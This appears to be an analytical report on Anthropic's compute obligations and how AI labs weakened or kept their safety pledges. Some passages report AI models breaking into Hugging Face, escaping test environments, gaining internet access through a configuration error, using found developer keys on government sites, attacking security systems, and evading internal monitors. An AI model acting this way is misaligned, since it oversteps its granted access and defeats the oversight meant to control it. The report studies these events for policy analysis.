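The first and third figures come from Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, the second from Forlini, and the fourth from Parekh (2026), in *AI*. They had to calculate their own totals because Anthropic left the total blank in the first version of its prospectus. It listed $265.6 billion of purchase commitments and $321.4 billion of leases that had not started by the end of June, plus about $245 billion of obligations added later. Global Data Center Hub warns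 that these measures overlap, so readers can't simply add them.

The totals of $750 billion and $800 billion are roughly consistent, because their main components add up to a figure between them. Broadcom's $161.2 billion of leases and the $475 billion of cloud purchases come to about $636 billion. Anthropic also expects to pay $125 billion to $150 billion for additional Google-designed chips between 2028 and 2031, which brings the total to between $761 billion and $786 billion. Kahn and Parekh may have added the components differently.

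Anthropic supplied the missing figure in its November amendments. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) gives the first official total, $895.4 billion, and EconoTimes gives the later one. Both totals cover signed purchases and leases, including some that the press totals probably left out. But Anthropic excludes the estimate for 2028 to 2031 from its table of obligations, and adding it would take the total past $1 trillion.

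None of these figures is the amount Anthropic must pay whatever happens. The "at least" in the $475 billion total is misleading because the total includes the full $120.5 billion for SpaceX, which is a maximum. Without SpaceX, the cloud purchases come to $354.5 billion.

### Customers can leave much sooner

Anthropic's customers have committed to much less. Kahn reports that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses paying for what they used, and that many contracts let customers cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. In June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, or roughly two months of sales at the third-quarter rate. It has been trying to sign more customers to multi-year contracts with minimum payments by offering lower prices.

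Anthropic says in its prospectus that it must grow its customer base and "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments, but it also expects its growth rate to fall. The $70.7 billion due in the year after September 2026 is slightly more than Anthropic would earn in a year at its third-quarter rate, so it must grow or draw on its savings to pay for compute and its other expenses.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in December 2025 that the company planned for growth near the 10th percentile of what it thought possible, so that it could still pay if demand was lower than expected. That is some reassurance, but he said it before Anthropic signed most of the contracts. At the end of 2025, its purchase commitments and leases that had not yet started totalled no more than about $105 billion. Less than a year later, they totalled $900.9 billion.

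### A rival's owner as a supplier

In *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, Constantin (2026) reports that SpaceX, which owns Grok, had trouble connecting its Colossus 1 data centre to its others because of communication delays and mismatched chips. SpaceX rented the site to Anthropic instead.

Anthropic's compute contract with SpaceX has changed a great deal since it began in May 2026. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the two companies' filings. Under the June terms, Anthropic was to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a lower fee at the start. Either company could cancel on 90 days' notice after the first three months. The full term would have been worth about $44 billion to $46 billion.

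By October, the companies had agreed on more capacity. The price would be about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivered all of it, which Anthropic expected in December. Two agreements extend into 2029. Either company can first give notice in January 2027 on one and March 2027 on the other, so the earliest exits are around April and the end of May that year. If Anthropic left as soon as it could, it would pay roughly $12 billion to $19 billion, counting from the start of December, far less than $120.5 billion.

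The short notice period makes it cheaper for Anthropic to stop, but also lets a rival's owner withdraw the capacity without paying a penalty. Musk said in May that SpaceX, not Anthropic, had asked for the short term.

Anthropic may depend on SpaceX more than the June terms suggest. SpaceX reported that one customer accounted for 34.5% of its third-quarter revenue, or about $5.03 billion, and Bloomberg identified the customer as Anthropic. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute in the same quarter, so SpaceX probably supplied most of that capacity.

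### A three-month halt

"Stopping" can mean at least three things. A developer can halt training, finish a model but withhold it from customers, or stop serving customers altogether. The following example uses a company like Anthropic and makes four assumptions:

- Revenue is $17 billion a quarter and compute costs $9.9 billion, as in Anthropic's third quarter of 2026.
- A third of the compute, worth $3.3 billion, serves customers. The rest, worth $6.6 billion, goes to research and training. (Anthropic used slightly less than a third for customers in the first half of the year.)
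- No supplier forgives or postpones a payment during the three months.
- A new model would raise revenue by 20% from the day of its release. This figure is invented.

| | Halt training | Withhold a finished model | Stop all service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute bill still due | $9.9bn | $9.9bn | $9.9bn |
| Compute available for other uses | Up to $6.6bn | None | $3.3bn |
| Revenue lost during the halt | None | $3.4bn | $17bn |
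| Revenue delayed until later | $3.4bn | Included above | Depends on who returns |

If the company halts training, it can use the spare capacity for something else. Anthropic says it manages its compute as "a single, fungible pool", which suggests it can move much of its capacity between jobs. Safety research could use some, though probably not $6.6 billion's worth at once, because researchers need time to design experiments. The upper limit assumes the company halts all its other research, so a narrower halt would free less.

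Serving more customers may be the easier use of the spare capacity, since Anthropic says demand has consistently exceeded its available compute. In the example, compute worth $3.3 billion supports $17 billion of sales. At that rate, a tenth of the spare capacity would bring in $3.4 billion, as much as the company loses when its next model arrives three months late. The extra customers might pay less, and some work can't move between chips, but halting training doesn't have to reduce revenue at first. The main cost comes later, if a rival releases a better model and customers switch.

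Withholding a finished model costs more in the short run because the company keeps training and frees no capacity. It has already paid to develop the model but earns no additional revenue from it. The $3.4 billion will arrive later if customers wait, but may be lost if they leave.

Stopping all service costs far more. Anthropic's operating expenses apart from compute were about $5.6 billion in the third quarter, excluding a non-cash charge for matching donations. With no revenue, a company like it could use up about $15.5 billion in three months. Anthropic has close to $250 billion, so it would survive, but business customers who need AI every day would have to find another supplier.

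A longer halt would be harder to afford because Anthropic signed its contracts expecting to grow. If its revenue stayed at the third-quarter level until the end of 2030, it would take in about $288 billion, for a total of nearly $540 billion including its cash. Its existing commitments for that period are $451.6 billion. That would leave about $20 billion a year for staff and everything else, slightly less than it spends on them now, and nothing for the additional chips it expects to start buying in 2028. Anthropic could therefore stop growing for a year or two without running out of money, but not indefinitely unless it cut costs or changed its contracts.

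### Reselling capacity and renegotiating contracts

If chips are scarce, a supplier may not mind taking capacity back. SpaceX told the US securities regulator in June that Anthropic's capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers". Its other customers include Google, which pays $920 million a month according to *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute* (Kowalski, 2026), and the start-up Reflection AI, which pays $150 million a month according to *SpaceX Reflection AI deal* (Constantin, 2026).

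Anthropic benefits from this demand only if it can rent out the capacity itself or the supplier agrees to release it from the contract. It would also have to find buyers while its rivals were still expanding. If several developers halted at once, they would all be trying to sell spare capacity at the same time, and the price would fall.

Suppliers can also agree to wait for their money, as Broadcom's notes already allow. If Anthropic used the notes to postpone $1 billion of rent for a year, it would owe about $93 million in interest at the normal rate, or about $136 million at the higher rate. That is expensive for a company with plenty of cash, but much less than losing the chips would cost.

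*Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the yearly value of each supplier's contract with that supplier's total revenue. The share is 1.5% for Amazon, 2.1% for Microsoft and 4.1% for Google's parent company, so all three could easily tolerate late payments. Amazon also values its investment in Anthropic at $238.7 billion, more than twice the minimum that Anthropic must spend with it, so it would probably lose far more on that investment if Anthropic failed than from a few months of late payments.

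Smaller suppliers depend on Anthropic much more. Its contract with Akamai, a cloud company, is worth 39% of Akamai's revenue, and its contract with Nscale, which builds data centres, is worth about 23 times Nscale's current revenue. Nscale would have strong reason to accept a delay rather than lose such a customer, but it has so little other income that it might not be able to wait.

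## How the main safety pledges changed

OpenAI and Anthropic each promised to stop developing a model if it became too dangerous for their safeguards. Anthropic withdrew its promise in February 2026. OpenAI still had a version of its promise that August, when it slowed work on a model for safety reasons. Both companies have also loosened other pledges but kept some that were expensive or slowed them down.

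### OpenAI's promise to assist a safer rival

OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018, before it had a commercial arm. It was concerned that the last stage of building AGI could become a race without time for safety precautions, so it promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. It described a typical trigger as a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

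OpenAI has never announced that a rival met this condition. It left the details to case-by-case agreements and decides for itself whether a rival shares its values and how close it is to AGI. A breach would therefore be almost impossible to prove. But OpenAI's conduct has not followed the spirit of the promise. Anthropic is an obvious candidate for such a project, since former OpenAI researchers founded it partly out of concern about safety, but in 2024 OpenAI asked its own investors not to fund Anthropic.

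### The pledge of 20% of compute

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. The company promised to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over four years.

The words "to date" made the promise smaller than it sounded. If a company has secured 100 units of compute and promises 20 of them, its commitment stays at 20 units even if its total reaches 400 a year later. The promised share would then be only 5% of the total.

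The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune then reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with its work, that the team's compute budget never came close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. OpenAI disbanded the team and moved the remaining members to other research groups.

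In a letter to US senators that summer, OpenAI said it had always meant the 20% for safety work across the whole company. The 2023 announcement gives this some support, because OpenAI wrote there that it expected many teams to contribute. But the pledge was for work on aligning superintelligence, and "safety" can also include routine work such as blocking harmful requests to ChatGPT. OpenAI gave the senators no figures, so outsiders couldn't check whether it had kept even this broader version of the pledge. The evidence that it broke the pledge comes from Leike and anonymous sources, but nothing OpenAI has published contradicts them.

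### The Preparedness Framework and its clause on rivals

In December 2023, OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework, which it called "a living document" (OpenAI, 2023). The company said it would score each model from low to critical on four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and autonomous action. It would release only models that scored medium or lower with safeguards in place, and would stop developing any model that scored critical even with safeguards.

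OpenAI rewrote its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025 and kept a condition for stopping development. Under the 2025 version, a model with "High" capability needs adequate safeguards before release. A model with "Critical" capability also needs them during development, and OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified what those safeguards are. A group of senior staff advises on whether the safeguards are adequate, and OpenAI's leadership decides.

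OpenAI's updated safety framework no longer covered persuasion. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) described this as a decision that mass manipulation was not a critical risk. OpenAI said it removed persuasion because the framework now covered only "severe harm", meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It said it would handle persuasion through its usage rules and by investigating misuse.

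OpenAI also added a clause that lets it lower its own requirements if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. OpenAI reasoned that a careless rival would raise the risk to everyone and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could help.

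The duty to announce the change is useful because it keeps the company from lowering its standards quietly. The other conditions are weaker than they look. A company that only has to be safer than a careless rival can lower its standards a long way. The more dangerous the rival has already made the world, the easier it is to argue that one more risky model adds little danger.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) said the new version had "stronger requirements". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the blog ailabwatch, agreed that the new version was clearer and took more account of models misbehaving inside the company. But the post noted that OpenAI had not said how sure it must be that its safeguards work, and concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

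### What OpenAI did when a model reached the Critical level

OpenAI's stop condition faced its first real test in the summer of 2026. In July, during testing, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in a different model, Astra. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required.

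OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for the latest models the company meant to release. OpenAI also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run and kept many other jobs waiting until they met a higher security standard. It restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI classified Astra as Critical and judged the safeguards sufficient for release (*Path to Astra*, 2026). It released the model two days later.

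OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development but did not halt all of it, continuing smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It could argue that the duty to halt began only on 1 September, when it made the classification, and that it had specified the safeguards by then. On that reading, it did more than required by slowing down on preliminary evidence. But that reading also weakens the stop condition, because a company that controls the classification date can always finish its safeguards first.

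OpenAI now runs automatic monitors whenever Astra uses tools, and estimates that they add roughly 20% to the compute for the work they cover. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) calls this "a fifth of the machine", which overstates it because OpenAI doesn't monitor all its computing this way. She also reports that OpenAI had underestimated the model that broke into Hugging Face, and so ran it without such monitoring.

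The evidence that the safeguards are sufficient comes mainly from OpenAI's own tests. In one, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried this 56% of the time, and Astra never did. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) discloses that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers told it to, and that it was less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating reasoning.

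In 2025 OpenAI had said it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. It announced a rewrite on 18 August because models were approaching or reaching the thresholds it had imagined in the document, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Two weeks later, before finishing the rewrite, it classified Astra as Critical under the old text. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in late September, said developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company was still working on a framework to put that into practice.

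OpenAI paused again from 20 September to 1 October, halting training and evaluation of its most capable models after its monitors caught a research model exploiting a configuration error to get limited internet access. Under rules the company announced on 18 November, models and their safeguards must pass a safety review before moving from research to use by staff, and again before public release, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. The same day, California's attorney general said the state had sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which its AI agents had escaped testing environments.

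### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first framework of its kind, in September 2023. The policy defined AI Safety Levels, with stricter safeguards for more dangerous models. Anthropic pledged to pause training or delay release if it developed more capable models faster than it could put the matching safeguards in place. It later summarised the policy as a promise "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

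The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) had a narrow exception. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI, explains that the company could loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024, Anthropic widened the exception so that it could lower its safeguards if a rival passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections. OpenAI added a similar clause six months later.

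Anthropic never paused under the policy, but the policy affected its behaviour. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with the third level of safeguards, including filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, although it wasn't sure the model was dangerous enough to need them. Eight days earlier, it had amended a footnote so that the level's security standard no longer had to protect the model against theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic (2026) calls this a "minor revision" in its log of changes to the policy, but it made the level easier to meet.

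Anthropic also admitted in 2024 that it had not fully followed its own rules. It had finished one set of tests three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. It judged these lapses to pose minimal risk. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six, saying this would avoid rushed work.

### What version 3.0 removed and added

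Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0 on 24 February 2026. The table shows the main changes.

| Subject | Before | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready in time | Pause training or delay release, subject to the exception for rivals | No promise to pause |
| Security against theft by hostile states | Anthropic must achieve it for more dangerous models | A recommendation for the whole industry |
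| A model that could replace a junior researcher | Anthropic must show how it has made the risks acceptable | No separate threshold |
| Dangerous weapons covered | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Chemical and biological |
| Regular public reports on overall risk | Not required | Every three to six months |
| Safety goals | Few details for future levels | A published list of specific, non-binding goals |

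Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for the change. First, its danger thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but even a long laboratory trial had not settled whether they would help someone make a weapon. Second, governments had moved slowly, although Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade them to act. Third, a single company might be unable to achieve the higher levels of protection. Anthropic cited a report from RAND, a research organisation, which had judged security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

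Anthropic also argued in the policy that if it stopped while others continued, less careful developers would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do useful safety research. The old rules had also given it an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could trigger a pause.

The requirement in the third row of the table might soon have applied. On 10 February, two weeks before the change, Anthropic said its newest model had not crossed the threshold for replacing a junior researcher, but that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult". Version 3.0 replaced that threshold with a higher one, for AI that could fit two years of progress into one. Anthropic did publish a report on the risk of sabotage by the new model, as it had promised when it launched the previous model.

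Anthropic still promises to maintain its existing safeguards, whatever other developers do. It will also try to match a rival's safeguards if they work better and cost about the same. It intends to adopt the stricter measures on its industry list if other companies also adopt them, or if it has a clear lead.

The published goals are less demanding. Anthropic sets them, describes them as "ambitious, yet achievable", and grades its own progress. By early April 2026 it had met two, but one was only to launch some ambitious security research projects, and the other was to complete an internal report. The risk reports are more valuable because they cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally, and because Anthropic must explain why it decided to go ahead. But it must bring in an outside reviewer only if a model is extremely capable and Anthropic has removed significant parts of the report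 from the public version.

Anthropic revised the policy three more times that spring. In version 3.1, in April, it clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought that appropriate. This freedom does not replace the old promise, since any company may pause if it wants to. Version 3.2 improved the policy by letting the trust that helps govern Anthropic request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. In version 3.3, in May, Anthropic revised its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons.

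### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Critics say Anthropic let people believe its promise to pause was binding, then withdrew it when it became inconvenient. Williams and Freund agree that many people understood the promise this way and that Anthropic failed to correct them. They also worry that other companies will copy the withdrawal but not the new reports. They think that releasing a model along with a report that its risk is unacceptable would draw much less attention than a pause.

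Williams and Freund are nevertheless fairly sympathetic to Anthropic. They had already thought the company unlikely to pause, and the exception for rivals would have let it continue anyway. To use that exception, Anthropic would have had to argue that its own models added little to the danger, even if that wasn't true. Williams and Freund think it better for a company to be honest about its limits than to leave in place a promise it won't keep, and they point out that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard.

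The argument that the promise was always conditional is stronger for the 2024 version than for the original. In 2023 the only exception was for an extreme emergency, and competition from other well-known developers would hardly have counted as one. Anthropic made a nearly unconditional promise, weakened it a year later in a footnote, and withdrew it after another 16 months. It had from the beginning reserved the right to amend the policy, so it did not break its own rules. But people who relied on the 2023 promise, perhaps when deciding whether to work there, have a fair complaint.

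It is also not obvious that honesty required Anthropic to drop the promise completely. The company could have narrowed it, for example by promising to pause for a fixed period or to get the board's approval before releasing a model above a certain level. Either promise would have cost far less than an indefinite pause. Williams and Freund suggest requiring board approval, along with minimum spending on the safety goals.

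At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Anthropic had also joined Google, OpenAI, xAI and twelve other companies in pledging not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below limits that each company sets for itself. Anthropic can therefore claim to comply, but its argument for continuing while others do is hard to reconcile with that pledge. OpenAI told governments in February 2025 that it "remains committed" to its summit pledges (OpenAI, 2025), and added its clause on rivals two months later.

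### Google DeepMind and xAI

Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Under it, the company would pause development or release, or take other protective steps, if a model approached a dangerous level of capability before safeguards were ready. This was a weaker commitment than Anthropic's because the company could choose a response other than a pause. In February 2025, Google DeepMind added an approach to handling models that might deceive their developers. In September, it added harmful manipulation to the dangers it tracks, five months after OpenAI had removed persuasion from its own list. It also extended its safety reviews to some models used only internally.

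In February 2025, Google dropped a pledge in its 2018 AI principles not to work on weapons or on surveillance that violated international norms. Demis Hassabis and another senior executive, James Manyika, explained the change by citing global competition in AI and arguing that democracies should lead its development. This was a considerable reversal for Hassabis, since a ban on military use had been one of DeepMind's conditions when Google bought it.

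Google has also been late to report its tests. It made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published the accompanying safety document about three weeks later. Google defended the delay by saying the first release was experimental, but the public could already use the model.

xAI issued a draft framework in February 2025 that applied only to future models, and said it would publish a revised version within three months. It took six. In the meantime it released Grok 4 without a safety report, which it supplied in August along with the finished framework. That framework has some unusually exact limits. For example, xAI said it would deploy a model only if it lied in fewer than half the cases on a standard test of honesty. A numerical limit makes a breach easy to detect, but this one permits a model that lies almost half the time under the pressure of the test.

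California, New York and the European Union have begun to require large developers to publish safety frameworks. In May 2026, OpenAI issued a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how it meets such rules, but kept the Preparedness Framework as its main policy (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic has a similar compliance document. Anthropic's legal duties therefore stayed in place when it weakened its pledges in version 3.0, but those duties don't include a promise to pause.

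### How well companies keep their commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) tests whether companies kept a different set of promises. In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight commitments to the US government, including to test models before release and to protect them from theft. The researchers broke each commitment into specific actions and looked for public evidence that each company had taken them.

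OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, while the average was a little over half. The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to copy to steal it. They averaged 17% on that commitment, and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

These scores measure disclosure as much as conduct. A company with excellent security may have good reason to keep the details from thieves, but it would score zero on security if it published nothing. A company can also score well by describing a practice that it follows badly. OpenAI's failure to give its Superalignment team the promised compute did not affect its first-place ranking, because that promise was not among the eight scored.

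In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues graded the promises themselves, using 65 criteria that covered how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks and assigns responsibility for them. The twelve frameworks had a median score of 18%, and a company that combined the best features of all of them would have scored only 52%. Few companies had set numerical limits on acceptable risk or stated what level of capability would make them pause. Within three months of the evaluation, Anthropic, which scored highest, rewrote its framework and removed the promise to pause.

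## Whether shortage of money explains the changes

Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause in the same month that it raised $30 billion. OpenAI paused training twice in 2026 while seeking new investment. Neither case fits the simple idea that developers weaken their safety pledges when they run short of cash. Government policy, rivalry between developers, or the discovery that a pledge was unworkable could also explain the changes.

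### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | Which company changes | Which pledge | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortage of cash | One with a short runway and few willing funders | Any that costs money or delays revenue | Before or during a difficult funding round |
| Rivalry | One trying to keep up with competitors, rich or poor | Those that cost time, above all stop conditions | When a rival catches up or pulls ahead |
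| Government policy | One that sells to the government or needs its approval | Whatever officials dislike or no longer expect | Soon after an election, a new law or an official demand |
| Unworkable pledge | The one with the most specific promise | Only the parts that failed | When a model gets close to the threshold |

If a shortage of cash is the main cause of the changes, rich companies should keep their expensive pledges. When a rich company drops one, that is evidence against the cash explanation.

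### Funding at the time of each change

The table lists the main changes and, for comparison, OpenAI's pauses in 2026, when it largely kept its stop condition.

| Date | What the company did | Its funding position | Short of cash? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–24 | OpenAI gave its Superalignment team far less compute than promised | Depended on Microsoft, which paid largely in cloud credit | Possibly |
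| October 2024 | Anthropic widened its exception for rivals | Burned $5.6bn that year, with server costs above its sales | Possibly |
| February 2025 | Google dropped its pledge not to work on weapons | Had its own large profits | No |
| April 2025 | OpenAI added a clause on rivals and stopped tracking persuasion | SoftBank had just agreed to lead an investment of up to $40bn | Unlikely |
| February 2026 | Anthropic dropped its promise to pause | Raised $30bn that month | No |
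| July to October 2026 | OpenAI twice paused some training, then resumed | Had over $100bn but wanted more | No |

Money may have been tight at the time of the first two changes, but even for those, there is little evidence that a shortage was the cause. OpenAI had the chips it had promised its safety team and chose to use them for other work. A company short of resources would still be expected to break that kind of promise first, since chips given to a safety team can't be used for products. Amazon agreed to invest another $4 billion in Anthropic one month after Anthropic's 2024 change, but nothing public suggests that Amazon asked for the change, and the new exception was about competitors.

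### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic began 2026 with $20.3 billion in cash and short-term investments, before the $30 billion funding round. It could have paid for a pause of several months, so a shortage of cash can't explain why it dropped the promise.

A weaker version of the cash explanation may still hold. At the time, Anthropic expected to burn cash until 2028, so its executives probably thought they would need investors again. They couldn't have known that its operations would generate cash in the first half of the year.

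Anthropic's explanation was mainly about rivals. Semafor quotes an executive who told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Government inaction also played a part. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, quotes the Anthropic researcher Sam Bowman as saying the environment had turned out "less promising than we'd expected for policy and coordination".

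There is also good evidence that parts of the pledge were unworkable, because Anthropic's tests couldn't determine whether a model had crossed some thresholds. But a company that can't meet a safety standard can still keep a promise to pause. Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, recalls Anthropic employees telling him they were ready to pause if they couldn't protect their models from state-backed hackers. Habryka agrees that the old policy was "obviously unworkable", but adds the qualifier "given what Anthropic is trying to do". The promise was unworkable only for a company determined to stay at the frontier, so this explanation partly depends on rivalry.

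Google changed its pledges without needing outside investors. It dropped the weapons pledge two weeks after President Trump had taken office and revoked the previous administration's order on AI safety, which fits the government explanation. Google's executives cited global competition. The company also tightened some commitments later that year. A developer can therefore loosen a pledge without being short of cash, though shortages may still affect other companies.

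### Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms

In the same week that it dropped the promise to pause, Anthropic refused the US Defense Department's demand to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic would not allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reports that the department cut its use of Claude and labelled the company a supply chain risk. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks. OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns, but critics thought its agreement allowed broad military use.

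Anthropic's contract was worth up to $200 million, about 4% of its 2025 revenue. The label put much more of its business at risk, because Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic. Taken literally, that would have applied to Amazon and Google, two of its main compute suppliers. The formal order was narrower, and Anthropic challenged it in court.

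Anthropic's refusal to give in shows that government pressure and rivalry don't always prevail. The refusal fits the cash explanation, since a company that had just raised $30 billion could afford to lose a customer. But Anthropic had the same money when it dropped the promise to pause a few days earlier, so its funding can't explain why it kept one limit and not the other.

The likely consequences may explain the difference better. Losing the contract would barely affect Anthropic's finances, while a long pause could make it lose its place at the frontier. A developer can also judge the consequences of refusing a demand today more easily than those of a promise about a future model. Mowshowitz likewise sees more hope in a developer taking a stand now than in a promise to take one later.

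The dispute did not put investors off. In May 2026, Anthropic raised another $65 billion.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 are the clearest cases of a developer slowing down while seeking money. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing share offerings in August. Four days before OpenAI announced that it had paused some work, Anthropic said it didn't need to pause if it followed the safeguards in its report. OpenAI therefore slowed down without assurance that its main rival would do the same.

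In its account of the first pause, OpenAI describes "great cost and delays to frontier research". Immediately after its models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, the company stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on tasks that could execute code or reach the internet. It then checked each kind of work before letting it resume, giving priority to safety research. The two-week pause in reinforcement learning was only part of this slowdown.

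OpenAI announced the second pause within hours of disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that agents had used developer keys they found to collect data from the Department of Education, though all of it was public. The company said it expected to pause again. Three days later it delayed a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI was worried about unauthorised behaviour.

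OpenAI could easily afford these pauses. Early in 2026 it budgeted $32 billion for training that year. If all of that compute had stood idle during both pauses, which lasted two weeks and eleven days, the waste would have been about $2.2 billion, roughly 2% of the cash it held at the end of September. The actual waste was lower because some work continued, but this estimate excludes the revenue OpenAI lost by releasing models later.

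The federal government did not force OpenAI to stop. Condon reports that Trump said the same week that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". California's law on safety frameworks may have influenced OpenAI, but its fines are tiny for a company of that size.

Keeping staff may have mattered more than a shortage of money. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that even more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause. OpenAI's head of safety systems, its head of ethics and two other senior staff had recently left. Since investors pay for researchers as well as models, a pause can make financial sense even for a company that is raising money.

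The incidents are the most obvious cause of the changes. A source told Axios (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026) that the break-in at Hugging Face had begun a broader change in how developers thought about scaling safely. None of the four explanations includes accidents, yet an accident seems to have mattered more than rivalry and the wish for new funding, at least for a few weeks.

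### Direct evidence of motive

The clearest statement from an executive that capital mattered more than a principle is in a memo Dario Amodei sent to Anthropic's staff, which Wired published in July 2025. Amodei explained why the company would seek money from Gulf states, including the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. The year before, Anthropic had ruled out Saudi investment on national security grounds.

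Amodei wrote that the region had $100 billion or more to invest and that it would be much harder to stay at the frontier without it. He accepted that the investment would probably enrich dictators. He wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle on which to run a business. He also worried that investors who might join later rounds would gain some "soft power" over Anthropic. He proposed raising as much as possible without other concessions and refusing if the investors asked for more.

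Amodei's memo explained accepting Gulf money by the cost of keeping up with rivals, not an immediate shortage of cash. Two months later, Anthropic raised $13 billion from investors including Qatar's sovereign fund. The memo is strong evidence that the need for capital changed whose money Anthropic would accept, but it does not show that Gulf investors wanted a weaker safety pledge. Anthropic has not reported any such request.

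Employees have raised the same concern more recently. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. Many employees no longer believed that the strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted to stop training new models. Researchers and employees with direct knowledge of the models feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

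These employees' worry is more credible because they are in a position to know and many of them own shares that would gain from a successful release. But they were predicting what executives might do, and when the article appeared, both companies were holding the models back. Anthropic told Mills that it might slow down "even when it costs us", and OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases.

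Six days later, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model from November to January. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that the delay was mainly to improve the model's alignment and protect it from theft, and that no specific incident had prompted it. Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Anthropic had close to $250 billion by then, so both decisions fit the prediction that rich companies can afford caution.

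Holding a model back from customers costs a developer less if its staff can still use it. In August, Anthropic said it had no plans to release a system it called Model 2, but Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that employees used it heavily for coding and generating data. Anthropic described Model 2 as one of many exploratory models it never meant to sell.

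Fortune (2026) reports that Marks, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, blamed both commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors for the decision to keep building. That account matches several executives' public statements, but it doesn't show which pressure is stronger.

### Staying attractive to capital

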